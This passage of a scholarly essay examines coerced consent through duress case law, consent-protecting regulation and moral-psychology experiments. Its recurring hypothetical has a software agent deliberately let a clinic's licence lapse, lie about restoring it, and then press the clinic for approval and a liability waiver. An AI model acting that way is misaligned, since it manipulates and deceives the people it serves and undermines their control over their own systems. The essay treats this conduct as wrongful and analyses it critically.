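The owners reasonably argued that they had never made a binding contract to supply the second ship, so they could refuse to supply it except on their own terms without breaking any contract. Their offer on 28 April was better than no ship at all, and they said they were merely taking advantage of the market. Cooke replied that their original breach was the root cause of the problem. He thought it would be very odd if a threat to break a contract could be illegitimate pressure but a past breach could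 not, when the owners' later conduct had left the charterers with no realistic alternative.

That reasoning helps with a difficulty in Dougherty's Complaint Principle, which requires a penalty for refusal and so fits awkwardly when the damage comes before the request. Cooke treated the earlier breach as part of the pressure, but he did not rely on the breach alone. According to Mondaq, pressure is likely to count as illegitimate when a party creates the predicament by a breach and then tries to exploit it, for example by going back on assurances.

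An agent could do the same to the clinic. It could let the licence lapse and promise to restore it, so nobody at the clinic calls the supplier during a ten-day grace period. On the tenth day, it could say it will help only if the clinic approves the switch and drops any claim about the lapse. The promise would cause much of the harm, because it would stop the clinic from trying to fix the problem itself.

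### The airline and the travel agent

Times Travel was a travel agent in Birmingham that sold almost nothing but flights on Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline flying directly between Britain and Pakistan. Several agents, including Times Travel, said the airline owed them commission.

On 14 September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end its contract with the agent Times Travel at the end of October. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would have put the agent out of business if it had gone on much longer. On 24 September the airline offered a new contract that restored the tickets but released the airline from all claims for past commission, and Times Travel signed it. Earlier that month the airline had refused a Times Travel director's request to take a draft away and get legal advice.

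The airline's notice and ticket cut weakened Times Travel's position before the demand, but the existing contract allowed both. The trial judge found that the airline owed commission, on a claim of more than £1.2 million, but genuinely believed that this commission had ended in 2010. He also found that it had given notice precisely so that agents would lose their claims. He allowed Times Travel to withdraw from the new contract, but the Court of Appeal and then the UK Supreme Court decided for the airline.

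Lord Hodge, writing for four of the five Supreme Court judges, said that English courts had so far recognised two kinds of lawful-act duress. In the first, a party uses its knowledge of a crime to obtain a benefit. In an 1866 case, for example, a man had forged his father's signature on promissory notes, and the bank got the father to take on the debt by implying that it would otherwise prosecute the son. In the second, a party facing a legal claim uses illegitimate means to manoeuvre the claimant into a vulnerable position, and so forces the claimant to give up the claim. His examples of this are Borrelli v Ting and The Cenk Kaptanoglu.

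The original clinic case does not quite fit Hodge's description of manoeuvring, because the agent asks only for approval to switch. It would fit better if the approval form also released the agent's company from liability for the lapse. Hodge says the limits of the doctrine are not fixed, but he wants judges to be cautious about extending it, especially between businesses.

### Bad faith or bad conduct

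The judges disagreed about how to tell illegitimate manoeuvring from hard bargaining, and much of the disagreement concerned an earlier case, CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher (1994). Gallaher, a cigarette supplier, delivered a consignment to the wrong CTN warehouse, and thieves took it before anyone could move it. Gallaher wrongly believed that CTN had to bear the loss. It demanded the £17,000 price and threatened to stop giving CTN credit on future orders, which it was free to do. CTN paid the money, then sued to recover it and lost. The Court of Appeal thought it critically important that Gallaher honestly believed CTN owed the money.

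Gallaher's mistake had led to the theft, but its power over CTN came from being the only distributor of several popular brands. It had not weakened CTN in order to make the demand.

Lord Burrows, the fifth judge in Times Travel, thought a demand that someone give up a claim is illegitimate if the party making it deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability to the demand and made it in bad faith. By bad faith he meant only that the party has no defence to the claim and does not genuinely believe it has one. In his view, the airline met the first condition when it cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets to 60, and it won only because Times Travel had not proved bad faith.

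Hodge thought the airline would have won even if it had known it owed the money. English law has no general duty to bargain in good faith and no rule against using greater bargaining power, so he saw the cut in the number of tickets as a hard-nosed use of a monopoly. Duress required something more reprehensible, like Ting's forgery or the shipowners' misleading assurances.

The table shows how each judge would decide the three main disputes and two hypothetical variations.

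| | Lord Hodge | Lord Burrows |
|---|---|---|
| Borrelli v Ting | duress | duress |
| The Cenk Kaptanoglu | duress | duress, assuming the owners knew they had no defence |
| Times Travel, on the actual facts | no duress | no duress |
| Times Travel, if the airline had known it owed the commission | no duress | duress |
| CTN, if Gallaher had known CTN owed nothing | no duress | duress |

Burrows worried that a word like "reprehensible" would leave businesses unsure which contracts would stand. Hodge replied that bad faith is hard to prove, because companies often settle disputes without a clear idea of their legal rights. He also saw no difference in principle between demanding a waiver and demanding any other high price for a new contract. Burrows answers that his cases involve dishonesty about a right that already exists. A party can demand a high price for a new contract without being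 dishonest.

Both tests would probably apply to an agent's company that deliberately let the clinic's licence lapse, lied about restoring it, and then demanded a release from a claim it knew was valid. They would not apply if a bug caused the lapse and the company's request was honest, though the clinic might still be able to sue over the lapse itself.

Burrows's test is the clearer of the two, but it makes the result depend on what the stronger party believed about the law. Times Travel was equally short of tickets whether or not the airline was honest. In contract law there is a good reason to consider the stronger party's belief, because people need to be able to settle honest disagreements and rely on the result. It is less obvious why a company's honest mistake about what it owed the clinic should make the clinic's approval more genuine.

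### Two small shareholders

Hodge and Burrows both cite a New Zealand case, Dold v Murphy (2020), as an example of pressure that courts will allow. Three men owned a tourism company, and a buyer offered A$112 million for it. Dold and another owner held 46.9% each. Murphy, who held the other 6.2%, refused to sell unless each of them paid him an extra A$2 million. They paid, and Dold later sued to recover his payment but lost. The court called Murphy opportunistic but said he was entitled to act in his own interest.

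An i-law yearbook entry calls the case "greenmail" and adds that Murphy thought he had put in far more time than his small shareholding warranted. According to Lane Neave's *Opportunistic but not unlawful*, the other two could have avoided the problem with a shareholders' agreement that included "drag-along" rights, which let the majority make a minority holder join in a sale.

Murphy and Ting had similar power, since each could block a deal with a small shareholding, and each named a price for not doing so. Murphy had no duty to sell and had done nothing to make the others depend on him, whereas Ting had a duty to help the liquidators and had spent two years making them more desperate. Zimmerman's two island factory owners differ in roughly the same way, though here courts had to decide who kept the money. The contrast also favours a moralized baseline, because the two cases are hard to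 tell apart without saying what each man owed the other side. Burrows adds that Dold had a reasonable alternative, because he could have kept his shares. Without a deal, the liquidators would probably have had to end their work.

### What a verdict is evidence of

The judges in these cases had documents, dates and months or years of dealings to work from, and the losing side had every reason to point out facts that hurt the other side's case. In Times Travel, all five Supreme Court judges reached the same result but disagreed about why, which suggests that the result is more secure than either explanation of it. The results were not obvious, though, since Times Travel had won at trial, and an appeal court in Bermuda had decided for Ting before the Privy Council decided against him.

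A finding of duress seems to be stronger evidence about consent than a finding of no duress. Judges make duress hard to prove between businesses because they want companies to be able to rely on signed contracts, and because they think Parliament should deal with monopolies. Hodge accepts that this leaves a good deal of objectionable conduct unchecked. In CTN, one of the judges was uneasy that Gallaher could keep £17,000 after everyone knew that CTN had never owed it. So if a court does find duress, as it did with Ting's agreement, the consent was probably badly flawed. The consent may also have been poor in agreements that courts upheld, such as Times Travel's. Legislators have more freedom, since they can forbid an early step without waiting for someone to sign a contract because of it.

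### How far back the wrong can be

Some lawyers deny that the two manoeuvring cases involved lawful-act duress. Loke and Sin (2022), in *Constructing Lawful Act Duress*, report Paul Davies and William Day's view that each threat was part of a chain of events that included unlawful conduct. Ting had broken his duty to the liquidators and used forgery, and the shipowners had broken their contract. On this view, courts could drop the idea of lawful-act duress and just ask whether the party making the demand had acted unlawfully in the events leading up to it. Lee, in *Compromise and Coercion*, takes a middle position on The Cenk Kaptanoglu, describing the duress as based partly on a lawful threat.

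Loke and Sin object that nobody has said whether a minor breach affects every later demand or only a serious breach does, or how close to the demand the breach must come. They think that in both cases the unlawful acts were only part of the relevant circumstances, and that without the later exploitation there would probably have been too little to find illegitimate pressure.

The same questions arise for the clinic if a small unauthorised change the agent made a year ago now happens to make refusal difficult. The shipping case suggests looking at what the agent did once it knew the clinic had become vulnerable. An agent that disclosed the problem and offered to fix it would be in a much better position than one that waited and then made a demand.

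Other countries have not simply followed the 2021 decision. Gray, in *Lawful Act Duress in Australia* (2026), reports that the High Court of Australia has yet to decide whether lawful-act duress exists there as a separate doctrine. An appeal court in New South Wales has held that duress requires unlawful conduct, and would leave other cases to related doctrines such as unconscionable conduct. Gray mentions a 2023 proposal to confine lawful-act duress to threats connected with past unlawful behaviour, which would cover Ting and the shipowners. He doubts that the restriction is justified and argues for a test of good faith, which he says would change the outcome of some cases. Hodge expected courts to be more open to claims like Times Travel's in Canada and the United States, where contract law already includes duties of good faith.

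### Losing the right to rely on a yes

Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, argue that duress in all these cases is a fault in the position of the party applying the pressure, and that judges should stop looking for it in the other party's state of mind. Someone who claims a right under a contract is telling a particular person "you owe this to me", and needs standing to say so. People get that standing by treating the other person as able to decide for herself. Getting her agreement by improper pressure disqualifies them from relying on it, much as the police may not use a confession they got by torture.

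Kiener and Patterson allow businesses to bargain quite aggressively with each other, but not to create distress in order to exploit it. Their example is Totem Marine, in which the Alaska Supreme Court held that a company applied improper pressure by withholding money it owed to another company whose financial trouble it had caused. An agent that let a licence lapse to win approval for a switch would be doing much the same.

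A contract made under duress is voidable, meaning it stands unless the victim withdraws. The victim can lose the right to withdraw by affirming the contract after the pressure has ended. Kiener and Patterson's theory also explains these rules, which seem strange if consent is simply present or absent. On their account, the victim is deciding whether to hold the disqualification against the other party or waive it. Once the clinic had its old licence back, it could therefore decide to keep the deal because it liked the new system.

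However, voidability makes court decisions an imperfect guide to permission. A judge can cancel a debt or a waiver years later, as happened to Ting. But if the clinic's agent has already converted the records and deleted the originals, a later ruling cannot restore them, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the clinic's yes is sufficient to act on. A finding that the clinic may withdraw does not by itself establish whether the agent had permission when it acted.

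Kiener and Patterson would also drop the requirement that refusing must have been unreasonable. They imagine a manufacturer whose machine breaks down just before a deadline. Its regular supplier has the part but demands five times the usual price, and paying would hurt about as much as missing the deadline. Either choice would be reasonable, yet they call the demand coercive. They do expect victims to use any adequate legal remedy before giving in, if they have the time and means.

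But their supplier did not cause the breakdown, and English judges might well see only a high price, at least if the supplier had no duty to sell. Dold v Murphy supports the same conclusion. The theory is better at explaining why a party would lose the right to rely on an agreement than at showing which conduct is bad enough to forfeit it. It depends on the norms of each kind of relationship to identify that conduct, and people may disagree about those norms too.

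The relationship could still matter a great deal to the clinic. Kiener and Patterson hold fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must protect someone else's interests, to a much stricter standard than businesses bargaining with each other. If a trustee suggests a deal that benefits the trustee, even mild pressure can be disqualifying, and the beneficiary need not go to court first to stop it. The clinic gave its agent access so that the agent would look after its software. Whatever the law calls that arrangement, it is more like a trust than like Times Travel's dealings with an airline that owed it no loyalty. The courts' decision to let the airline cut off the tickets is therefore a weak argument for letting an agent cut off the licence.

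## Permission laws that restrict preparation and protect refusal

By the time a court cancels an agreement for duress, the damage may be impossible to repair. Some permission laws therefore limit what an applicant may do before anyone has agreed. Lawmakers have used this approach for indigenous land, company mergers and historic buildings. Data-protection law instead limits the disadvantages a person may face for refusing.

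### Consulting before the work begins

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. The Indigenous Environmental Network's *Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)* quotes its requirement that states consult indigenous peoples to obtain their consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Another article requires states to do the same before approving projects on indigenous peoples' land. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, explains that consent is "free" if there is no coercion, intimidation or manipulation, and "prior" if the state seeks it sufficiently in advance.

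The Declaration is not a binding treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether a state must get consent or only make a serious attempt to. On either reading, the reason to ask early is that once a state has signed a contract and a company has spent money on it, a community that objects can probably change only the details.

The Sarayaku are a Kichwa people of about 1,200 who live in the Amazon forest of Ecuador. In 1996 Ecuador's state oil company signed a contract allowing a consortium that included the oil company CGC to explore an area covering much of their land. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' summary of *Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012) recounts how CGC tried to win them over. In 2000 it offered $60,000 for development works and 500 jobs, which their general assembly turned down. It paid individuals to recruit supporters. It also brought in a medical team that required patients to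 sign a list before treatment, which later became a letter supposedly asking for the oil work to continue.

Between October 2002 and February 2003 CGC moved into Sarayaku territory, at times under army protection. It cleared paths, built seven heliports and loaded 467 wells with about 1,433 kg of explosives for seismic surveys. The Sarayaku stopped their normal work and schooling for four to six months to guard their boundaries, and the people in the camps ran out of food.

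The court held that Ecuador had violated their right to consultation because it never consulted them before any of this work. The court said consultation belongs in the first stages of a development plan, "not only when the need to obtain the community's approval arises". Ecuador had suggested that CGC's contacts with the villages were a form of consultation, but the court replied that a state cannot hand this duty to the company that wants the oil.

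The Sarayaku never agreed to the exploration, so the court did not have to decide whether their consent would have counted with explosives already in the ground. But refusing could no longer restore the forest, and they lost more with each month they resisted.

CGC's payments to individuals change who answers the request, rather than the consequences of the answer. The clinic case doesn't include this kind of preparation. The court held that good faith rules out corrupting a community's leaders, setting up rival leaders, or bypassing its institutions through improper deals with individual members. The clinic's agent could do something similar by sending its request to the one employee likely to approve it.

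Ecuador owned the oil, but the Sarayaku owned the land above it. The full judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights quotes the 1992 land title, which kept everything underground for the state and allowed the state to extract it without interference if it met environmental standards. The court based the duty to consult on the Sarayaku's communal property and cultural identity. The state's position therefore seems different from that of the man in Zimmerman's example who takes back his own stolen car.

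Nobody had to prove that Ecuador or CGC meant to weaken the Sarayaku's position. The court ordered Ecuador to remove the explosives, consult properly about future projects and change its laws. According to Eurasia Review's *Ecuador*, the court also awarded the Sarayaku about $1.4 million. These orders could not return the Sarayaku to their position before the work began, and by the time of the judgment Ecuador had removed at most 17 kg of the explosives. The Sarayaku also complained that a decree Ecuador issued that July reduced consultation to handing out information, and any duty to follow a procedure can be weakened in this way.

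### Waiting for clearance before merging

Large companies that want to merge in the EU must notify the European Commission, and Article 7(1) of the EU Merger Regulation forbids them to carry out the deal before the Commission approves it. Vesterdorf, Holtsø and Nielsen (2019), in *The scope of the Standstill Obligation in the EU Merger Control Regulation*, link this standstill duty to the need to keep merger control effective. Two companies that have already shared their customers, staff and secrets are hard to separate, so a late refusal may achieve little.

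The telecom company Altice broke this rule when it bought PT Portugal. Cleary Gottlieb's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altices Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023) reports that the European Commission fined Altice €124.5 million for acquiring and using decisive influence over PT Portugal before the purchase was approved, and that the EU Court of Justice upheld most of the decision. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to PYMNTS's *EU Court Upholds Altice Gun Jumping Fine*.

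A dispute about two accounting firms came closer to the clinic's situation. According to Mondaq's *To Control or Not to Control*, KPMG's Danish business agreed on 18 November 2013 to merge with its rival EY, and gave notice the same day that it was leaving KPMG's international network. Denmark's competition council cleared the merger in May 2014, but in December it decided that the notice had breached the Danish standstill rule. Cooley's *Court of Justice of the European Union Clarifies Scope of Standstill Obligation* (2018) mentions two of the features at issue: the termination was irreversible and likely to affect the market. EY appealed. Denmark's rule follows the EU's, as Denmark explained in a paper for the OECD, so the Danish court asked the EU Court of Justice what the EU rule meant.

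Blocking the merger could no longer have kept the market as it was in early November, when KPMG Denmark belonged to a global network. The council would have had to choose between the merger and a Danish firm about to lose that network. The notice had made refusal less attractive, much as the lapsed licence did for the clinic.

The EU Court nevertheless held in 2018 that the notice was not a breach. An act carries out a merger only if it contributes, at least in part, to the change of control over the target, and KPMG Denmark's departure from its network gave EY no control over KPMG Denmark. Wilson (2018), in *The ECJ provides welcome guidance on the stand-still obligation in mergers*, approves of the judgment for cutting back the much wider reading the Commission had argued for. Vesterdorf and colleagues call the judgment a landmark, though one of them had been EY's lawyer in the case.

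There is a good argument for the narrow reading. Companies planning a merger have to arrange loans, study each other's accounts and talk to their partners, and they need to know which of these steps could cost them a tenth of their turnover. KPMG Denmark also took much of the risk itself, since it would have been left without a network if the council had refused, whereas the clinic's agent put the risk on the clinic.

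A standstill rule, which forbids carrying out a deal early, does not stop someone from making the deal harder to refuse. It would prevent the clinic's agent from converting the records before it had approval, but would probably still let the agent turn off the licence renewal.

### Destroying what the review would protect

Before a US federal agency funds or licenses a project, it must consider the effects on historic properties and let a federal council comment. This is called a section 106 review. The agency may still approve a harmful project, but only after this review. An owner who expected the review to cause trouble could therefore knock the building down and then apply for a permit to build on an empty site.

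Congress responded with a rule against anticipatory demolition, which GovInfo publishes as section 306113 of title 54. It bars federal agencies from giving a loan, permit or other assistance to certain applicants. eCFR's *Protection of Historic Properties*, the current federal regulations, restate the conditions:

- the applicant intentionally did significant harm to a historic property to which the permit would relate, or allowed the harm when it had the legal power to prevent it; and
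- it intended to avoid the requirements of section 106.

The agency can still grant the permit if it consults the council and decides that the circumstances justify doing so. In its 1998 guidelines, the National Park Service also advised agencies to warn potential applicants early.

The reference to allowing harm would be useful in a rule for software agents, because an agent can let a licence lapse by doing nothing. Zimmerman struggled to separate prevention from a mere failure to help. The statute avoids much of that problem by covering both acts and omissions, but only where the applicant had the power to prevent the harm and meant to avoid the review.

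In *Committee to Save Cleveland's Huletts v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, O'Malley (2001) had to apply the rule to four disused ore-unloading machines, each about ten storeys tall, on Cleveland's lakefront. The port authority wanted to remove them as part of a dock expansion. In March 1999 it asked the Army Corps of Engineers for permission to dredge along 2,000 feet of the dock. The authority called this maintenance, but the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation recorded it as dredging to increase docking capacity. The Corps warned that dredging beyond the usual area would probably need a section 106 review, so the authority reduced its request to the 600 feet it had dredged before. The Corps issued the permit the next day. A year later, two of the machines had been demolished and the other two were in storage.

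Campaigners argued that the port authority had split its project to remove the machines first and apply for the rest of the dredging once there was little left to review. Judge O'Malley held that this claim came too early. The rule denies permits to applicants who have already carried out a demolition, and it does not require an agency to guess what someone will apply for later. The port authority had assured the Corps that it would need no more permits for the site, and nearly two years later it had not asked for any. The judge still revoked the permit, because the Corps had issued it without formally notifying the state preservation office and waiting 15 days for a reply.

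The dispute over dredging at the terminal lasted until 2018. Levenson (2018) reports for the Army, in *Buffalo District and partners sign Cleveland Huletts agreement*, that the parties then agreed on a way to restore the terminal's depth and gave themselves three years to decide what to do with the two surviving machines. So the port did eventually want to dredge again, though that does not prove it had planned to in 1999.

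AASHTO's *Preservation Pittsburgh v. Conturo* summarises a 2011 case with a worse outcome for the campaigners. They wanted the federal highway agency to stop the demolition of Pittsburgh's old hockey arena, because they expected the redevelopment to need federal money. The court held that the agency had no duty under the demolition rule until somebody applied for that money. The owner demolished the arena during the appeal, and the appeal court dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide.

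The rule denies applicants what they hoped to gain, so it can deter only those who expect to need a permit. Its intent test protects an owner who pulls down an unsafe wall without thinking about section 106, but it also helps an owner who can invent a plausible safety reason. In the clinic's case, the test would cover a deliberate lapse but not one caused by a bug.

Withholding permission can also hurt the person the rule is meant to protect. After the lapse, the clinic is better off switching, so a flat ban would penalize the clinic for what its agent did. A similar rule for agents would need an exception like the one in the statute.

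### When refusing costs money

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to use personal data on several legal grounds, including consent, which must be "freely given". Under the regulation's preamble, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. A company that could penalize refusal however it liked could get consent to almost anything.

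Meta had long offered Facebook and Instagram for free and used people's data to choose the advertisements they saw. In July 2023 the EU Court of Justice, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, rejected most of Meta's arguments that it could do this without consent. The court accepted that people can validly consent to data use by a dominant company. But they must be able to refuse any data use that isn't necessary for the service, and refusing must not force them to give up the service entirely. The company must therefore offer an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

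That November, Meta gave its European users a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying for a version without advertisements. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones.

Whether such a fee is a detriment depends on the baseline. Suppose Facebook is worth 12 a month to a user, the tracking bothers her as much as losing 5, and the subscription costs 10. She gains 7 if she consents, 2 if she pays and 0 if she quits Facebook, so she consents.

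| Baseline | Value to her | Refusing and paying, worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving, her only way to avoid the tracking before | 0 | better |
| The free service with tracking, as she used it before | 7 | worse |
| A free service without tracking | 12 | worse |

Meta could defend the comparison with leaving by arguing that nobody has a general right to a free social network, and that many newspapers offer readers the same choice between consenting and paying. But if the earlier tracking had no valid legal basis, Meta can hardly use it to present the fee as an improvement, much as Nozick's slave owner can hardly cite the usual morning beating to show that his proposal is generous.

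The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, concluded in an April 2024 opinion that large platforms will in most cases not get valid consent if users' only alternative is to pay. It said platforms should consider also offering a free option with advertising that uses less personal data or none. The board counted exclusion from a service that matters to someone's social or working life as a possible detriment, and warned against turning data protection into something people must pay for. On this view, the relevant comparison is close to the last row of the table.

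A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law that regulates the largest platforms and uses the same definition of consent. The Commission found that Meta had not offered a version that used less personal data but was otherwise equivalent. The decision covered March 2024 until November 2024, when Meta cut its subscription prices and introduced a free version with less personalised advertisements, some of which users could not skip.

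A rule about fees is not enough, because those compulsory advertisements can still lead our user to consent. If they and the remaining tracking reduce the free version's value to her by 3, it is worth 9 and she will refuse full personalisation. If they reduce it by 6, it is worth 6 and she will consent as before. The Digital Markets Act therefore also forbids platforms to worsen a service for people who use their right to choose, though its preamble allows a loss of quality that results directly from having less data.

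Meta objected that the Commission was forcing it to offer an inferior service. In December 2025 the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would let EU users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less data for advertising with more limited personalisation. The Commission planned to collect evidence on how the new model worked.

None of this required proof that Meta had set its fee to push people into consenting. The law mainly addresses what people would lose by refusing when the company asks, whatever the cause. For example, leaving a network becomes harder once a person's friends have all joined it, even if the company attracted them fairly.

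### What each design would block

| Design | What it forbids | Proof of intent | Main remedy | Harmless preparation it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | approving or starting a project before consulting | no | restoration, consultation, compensation | potentially a lot, since even minor site work must wait |
| Merger standstill | acts that contribute to a change of control before clearance | no, though a fine requires intent or negligence | fines | little |
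| Anticipatory demolition | seriously harming a historic property to avoid review | yes | denial of the permit | almost none |
| Freely given consent | making refusal detrimental | no, though a fine requires intent or negligence | invalid consent, fines | none directly, though it may rule out ordinary fees |

In merger and demolition cases, a public authority decides on behalf of other people, so the rules protect a decision process more than anyone's personal freedom. An applicant can still weaken the authority's position, as it could a private approver's, by making sure that nothing worth saving is left if the authority refuses.

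The strongest legal reason to cover preparatory actions is that remedies often come too late. When the Sarayaku won their case, most of the explosives were still in their forest. Pittsburgh's campaigners could not win anything once the arena was gone. A rule about timing is also easier to enforce than one about motives. Times Travel failed to prove that the airline had acted in bad faith. In the Sarayaku case, nobody had to prove motives, and Ecuador had to show that it had consulted the people properly before the work began.

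The main objection is that such a rule could stop useful work. If the clinic's agent had to ask before every step that might affect a later decision, it could hardly compare two suppliers. The American preservation regulations set a more practical standard. Before a section 106 review is complete, a federal agency may carry out non-destructive planning as long as this does not restrict later consideration of ways to avoid or reduce harm to historic properties.

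Under a similar standard, the clinic's agent could compare prices, test the new system on copies of the records and draft a plan for the switch. It could not let the licence lapse or delete the backups, because either would take away one of the clinic's options. The standard would also apply to a lapse caused by a bug, since it concerns the effect on those options and not the agent's purpose.

The restriction would also apply to reorganising records in a way that happens to make the old system expensive to keep. The clinic asked for that work, so banning it completely would be unreasonable. The agent should explain the effect and get approval before starting, while the old layout still exists.

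If the licence has already lapsed, the data-protection approach becomes more useful. The company running the agent could restore the licence at its own expense before it asks. If nobody can restore it, the clinic may still need the switch, but the company should not profit from having made it necessary. It could carry out the switch at cost, or help the clinic move to another supplier's system.

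## Experiments on how people judge and respond to arranged choices

Zimmerman and Wertheimer both support their theories with judgements they expect readers to share, for example that a kidnapper who strands his victim on an island and then offers him a job is coercing him. Psychologists have studied related judgements in people who have no theory to defend. They have also measured how often people say yes when the person asking has first arranged the situation.

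### Judging whether someone was forced

Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, gave 52 people at a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, a story from Aristotle. A storm is about to sink a ship, and the captain can save it only by throwing something heavy overboard. Some participants read that he threw his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and the rest read that he threw his wife overboard. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that he "was forced" to do it. The average was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife, although the storm was equally dangerous in both versions.

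The captains' alternatives differ considerably, since sparing a wife matters more than sparing cargo. A second experiment, with 56 people, matched the pressure more closely. A chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and hospital rules require doctors to obey. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and doesn't want her to recover, but knows the drug will cure her. In the other, the doctor likes her and knows the drug will kill her. Both doctors obey the same order against their own wishes, yet participants rated the first doctor as more forced (4.9 versus 2.9). When Phillips and Knobe asked another 60 people whether the doctor "did not really have the option" of refusing, the gap was wider (5.5 versus 2.9).

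Their explanation is that people call someone forced when every other option seems unavailable, and that a morally right option tends to seem available. Disobeying an order seems possible for a doctor when it would save a patient's life, but hardly seems an option when the aim is to keep her ill.

This is awkward for Zimmerman, who wanted to establish who is unfree without first deciding who has done wrong. Ordinary speakers don't seem to separate those questions. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* adds that moral views also affect whether people think someone caused an outcome, and whether he brought it about or merely allowed it. Zimmerman's prevention condition depends on a very similar distinction, so his intuitions about which owner is preventing something may already reflect the judgements about rights he meant to leave out.

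The results support Wertheimer less than they first appear to. People's answers changed because of the morality of the act done under pressure, which was killing in one version and harmless or helpful in the other. Wertheimer's baseline depends on what the proposer owes the approver, but the captain was under pressure from a storm, which has no obligations. The clinic does nothing wrong whether it switches systems or refuses, so these experiments don't predict what people would say about the clinic's case. Even if ordinary judgement matched a moralized baseline exactly, the baseline could still be wrong, since people who want to blame the doctor have a motive to deny that the doctor was forced.

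Later work has also found the effect, but it depends heavily on wording. Mandelkern and Phillips (2018), in *Sticky situations*, gave 812 people a version in which the captain orders a sailor to throw either cargo or passengers overboard. Each person rated two sentences from 0 to 100, in one order or the other. These are the averages for whichever sentence came first.

| Sentence | Cargo | Passengers |
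|---|---|---|
| The sailor was forced by the captain | 76.4 | 43.9 |
| The captain forced the sailor | 64.4 | 61.1 |

The two sentences seem to mean the same thing, but changing what went overboard shifted ratings by 32 points for one and 3 points for the other. The order of the sentences also mattered. People who first rated the passenger case at 43.9 went up to 59.5 for the sentence about the captain, while people who began with the captain stayed at about 61 for both. Mandelkern and Phillips suggest that naming the captain first makes people take his order into account, and that they can't easily ignore it afterward. On this view, people aren't being inconsistent, because they are answering with more of the causes in mind.

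In a survey, the public might answer "was the clinic forced to switch?" differently from "did the agent force the clinic to switch?" The agent could create a similar effect by reporting the lapse in its request without mentioning who caused it.

### The same predicament, made on purpose or by accident

Zimmerman's island cases vary who put the worker on the beach. None of these studies tests consent in the same way, by keeping the predicament fixed, varying whether the proposer, a stranger or a storm caused it, and asking participants whether the consent is genuine. The closest are Phillips and Shaw's experiments in *Manipulating morality*, which vary whether a third party created a predicament deliberately and measure judgments of blame.

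In the first experiment, 78 people read about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Hungry workers then hear on the news that a nearby village has plenty of food, and they raid it and kill people. In one version, the government planned all this to start a war. In the other, it destroyed the food by mistake during an economic programme. Nothing suggests that the workers know whether the destruction was deliberate. Participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid (4.35 out of 7) than when it had destroyed the food by mistake (5.32).

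The difference appeared again with larger samples and three other stories. Participants were also more inclined to say that the government *made* the workers attack when it had intended them to. This judgement, unlike their view of how wicked the government was, statistically accounted for much of the drop in blame.

Another experiment, with 334 people, is less convincing. The government always wants the workers to attack one particular village, and the workers attack either that village or one on the other side of the country. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the intended village (3.89 against 4.27), which Phillips and Shaw attribute to the match with the government's plan. But the news had mentioned spare food only in the intended village, so workers who raided a different one had a worse excuse, whatever the government wanted.

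If the main result applied in the clinic, people would see a deliberate lapse as more controlling than a bug, which would fit Zimmerman's intention condition. But it is doubtful that the result applies there. Garnett and Dougherty both distinguish excuses from invalid consent, so a finding about how much to blame hungry killers is weak evidence about whether consent is valid.

### Judging whether a yes counts

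In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) asked whether people think a person must actually decide well for their consent to be valid, or need only be capable of doing so.

In the first study, some participants read about a man called Marvin who agrees to ankle surgery. Depending on the version, he thinks it over carefully, could think it over but doesn't bother, or can't think it over. Other participants read similar stories about sex or a police search. In the second study, the careless Marvin gives in to an impulse, peer pressure or a superstition, or fails to inform himself, and participants are told outright that surgery is the wrong choice for him.

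The third study is about property. Jessica is recovering in hospital when Sam asks if he can sell her diamond bracelet, which is precious to her. She says yes, and he sells it online to Melanie, who knows nothing about this. In the version where Jessica can't think properly, heavy medication is the reason. Participants rate consent on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Thinks it through | Able to, but doesn't | Unable to |
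|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (364 people): consent | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Study 2 (384 people): consent | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Study 3 (153 people): consent | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |
| Study 3: Melanie now owns the bracelet | 81% | 57% | 21% |

In the first two studies, participants did not think consent counted for less when it was given carelessly, though they recognized this as a poor way to decide. In the first study, they were also less inclined to think the careless person had made the right choice. The third study is weaker evidence. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers had to drop about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and careless consent did count for less in that study. Some participants explained that they didn't believe a woman just out of surgery was thinking clearly, whatever the story said.

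Participants also judged Sam separately from the sale. When Jessica was competent but careless, they mostly thought he was wrong to go ahead, but still tended to say that she had consented and that Melanie could keep the bracelet. Healey's account also allows this combination.

These studies deliberately left out interference by other people, so they don't show that most people would accept the clinic's consent as genuine, even though the clinic is competent and knows the facts. The closest case is peer pressure, but Marvin's friends did nothing to make the consequences of refusing surgery worse.

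There is also a reason not to base a consent rule directly on findings like these. In earlier experiments, Sommers found that people tend to call an agreement consensual even when one side got it by lying, for instance about having HIV or about a product for sale. Philosophers and lawyers mostly say that such lies invalidate consent. If popular opinion decided whether consent was genuine, an agent that falsely told the clinic its licence had expired would have genuine permission to switch. Few people designing a consent rule would accept that, and if they reject popular judgement about lies, they need another argument for relying on it about lapsed licences.

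### Professionals and paid volunteers

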